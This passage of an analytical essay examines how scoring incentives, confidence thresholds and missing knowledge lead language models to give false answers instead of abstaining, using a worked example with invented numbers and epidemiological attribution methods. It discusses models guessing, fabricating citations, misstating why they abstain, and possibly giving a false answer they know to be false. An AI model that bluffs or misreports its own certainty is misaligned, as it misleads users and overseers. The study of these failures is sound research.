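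To measure the effect of the incentive, a developer has to keep the wording fixed and vary only the size of the penalty, because wording also affects how often a model abstains. With the threshold fixed at 75%, Moon's models abstained on 10% of questions under one paraphrase of the rule and 35% under another. A line that permitted abstention without mentioning a threshold raised the figure to 55%. A model may also respond to the penalty but make poor use of its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that, in the model it examined, a one-point rise in confidence offset only about 0.66 points of the stated threshold. Some of the errors that remain under a stated penalty may therefore be ones the model could have avoided by making better use of its confidence.

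An external program can apply the threshold instead, but a better score doesn't prove that the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues did this at high penalties, GPT-5-nano's adjusted score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from −0.69 to −0.004. A program that never answered would have scored 0, and all ten models remained below that. Much of the gain could have come from answering less often. A fairer test would compare the score with that of a policy that withholds the same number of answers at random.

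### Comparing versions and prompts

If errors become more common after post-training, something in post-training contributed to them, but not necessarily the reward. For example, the post-trained models in Naboulsi's citation study may have invented sources because they had learned to follow instructions. Training copies of a model with different rewards, as Wei and colleagues did, tests the effect of the reward much better. Outsiders can't make either comparison for most commercial models, because the developers don't release the base versions.

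If a model consistently answers a question correctly under neutral prompts but wrongly under a different prompt, its answers alone don't show whether that prompt disrupted its recall or the model recalled the right answer but gave a false one. If its answers vary under neutral prompts, it was probably guessing. If it keeps giving the same false answer under neutral prompts, it may have learned a misconception, although models sometimes repeat invented answers too.

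A model's explanation of its own uncertainty is unreliable. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that models often abstain correctly but give the wrong reason, such as citing the limits of their own reasoning when the question leaves out necessary information.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions, all of which have an answer. It answers 550 from knowledge. Of the other 450, it abstains on 50 and guesses on 400, getting 20 right by luck and 380 wrong.

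The developer finds that the model's best internal signal of ignorance flags 290 of the 450 questions that the model cannot answer from knowledge, including the 50 on which it already abstains. The signal also flags 40 of the 550 that the model can answer from knowledge. If the model abstains whenever the signal flags a question, it will still guess on 160 of the 450. If 5% of those guesses are correct, as before, it will get 8 right and 152 wrong.

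| Intervention | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 570 | 380 | 50 |
| Abstain on flagged questions | 518 | 152 | 330 |
| Abstain on exactly the 450 unknown answers | 550 | 0 | 450 |
| Supply every fact, assuming the model uses it | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The policy change removes 228 false answers, but it also removes 40 true answers that the model knew and 12 lucky guesses, so the number of correct answers falls by 52. The change raises the score if the penalty for an error is more than 52/228, or about 0.23 points. Under binary grading, it lowers the score by 5.2 percentage points.

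If users would have preferred an abstention, the 228 falsehoods are candidates for misalignment under the Codex criterion. The other 152 aren't, unless someone finds a signal that distinguishes them from true answers.

Abstaining can reduce the total loss only partly, because withholding an answer also adds to it. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) counts an abstention as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 4 when the threshold is 75%. It proves that, with the same data, the option to abstain can at most halve the worst-case expected loss of a learner that sorts items into two classes. A coin flip between the classes loses 2 points on average, while abstaining loses 1. Abstaining helps more with birthdays, where a guess loses almost 4 on average. In the invented example, the loss falls from 1,570 to 938.

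### Why percentage shares mislead

Each of the 380 falsehoods occurred because the model lacked a fact and answered anyway, so they cannot be split into a percentage caused by missing knowledge and a percentage caused by guessing. Supplying every fact would remove all 380, and so would having the model decline to answer whenever it lacked the fact. By this measure, each cause accounts for 100% of the falsehoods, and the shares add up to 200%.

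Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases that have several causes. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* gives the example of heart disease caused by a combination of smoking, inactivity and poor diet. The same case is counted under each risk factor, so the factors' shares can add up to more than 100%. The paper also points out that having several causes means there is more than one way to prevent the disease.

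Removing the causes one at a time doesn't produce meaningful shares either, because the shares depend on the order. If the developer first makes the model abstain on flagged questions, policy accounts for 228 of the 380 falsehoods, or 60%, and missing facts account for the other 152. If the developer supplies the facts first, missing facts account for all 380 and policy for none. Averaging the two orders gives 30% for policy and 70% for missing facts. These shares add up to 100%, but neither intervention removes its averaged share of the falsehoods in either order.

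*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns weights to combinations of causes, so the total is exactly 100%. In the example, the combination of a missing fact and a guess would get all the weight. This describes the errors correctly but doesn't show which cause would be easier to remove.

*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* distinguishes using attributable fractions to divide up what is known about causes from using them to estimate the effect of an intervention. Only the second use gives a developer a clear quantity to measure. Another experiment can check a claim like "60% of false answers come from incentives" only if the claim specifies the intervention, as in "Abstaining on flagged questions removes 228 falsehoods and loses 52 correct answers."

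The overlap also complicates the account by Mohsin and colleagues, in which fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee a baseline of false answers and incentives amplify it. In the example, the same 228 falsehoods depend on both a gap in knowledge and a policy of guessing, so one can't subtract the baseline and attribute the rest to incentives, as the account suggests.

Even a formal breakdown of errors may not have independent parts. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) bounds how far classifiers that can abstain fall short of ideal performance, with separate terms for label noise, inaccurate predictions, poor ranking by confidence and a limited sample. But according to the paper, one design change can reduce several terms at once, for example by improving both the predictions and the ranking.

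### A floor that moves

The 152 remaining falsehoods are the minimum only for a particular signal. Naboulsi tried to detect one model's fabricated citations from its internal activity. A detector trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance, but the same kind of detector trained on citations ranked a fabricated citation above a real one 89% of the time. A developer who had tried only the first detector would have greatly overestimated how many fabrications were undetectable. In the invented example, a signal that also flagged 100 of the 160 remaining guesses would cut the falsehoods from 152 to 57, though the model might also withhold more true answers.

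A signal can also work on one set of questions and fail on another. Moon set a confidence threshold using labelled trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. At the 75% threshold, the models scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. The figure of 228 avoidable falsehoods is therefore an estimate for questions like those the developer used to set the signal.

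More memory or longer training would change the starting point, because the model might know more than 550 answers or recognise more of its gaps. Outsiders can rarely tell how much a model could still improve, because they don't know whether a missing fact was in the training data, and the model's answering policy distorts estimates of what it has stored. For heavily safety-tuned models, Li treats size estimates as lower bounds, because refusals can reduce measured knowledge by tens of percentage points.

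Search lowers the floor only if the model uses it on the right questions. If the model in the example searched whenever the signal flagged a question, it could turn many of its 330 abstentions into correct answers. The 152 falsehoods would remain because the signal doesn't flag those questions. Searching on every question could correct them too, but it would take 670 more searches, 510 of them on questions the model could already answer without searching.
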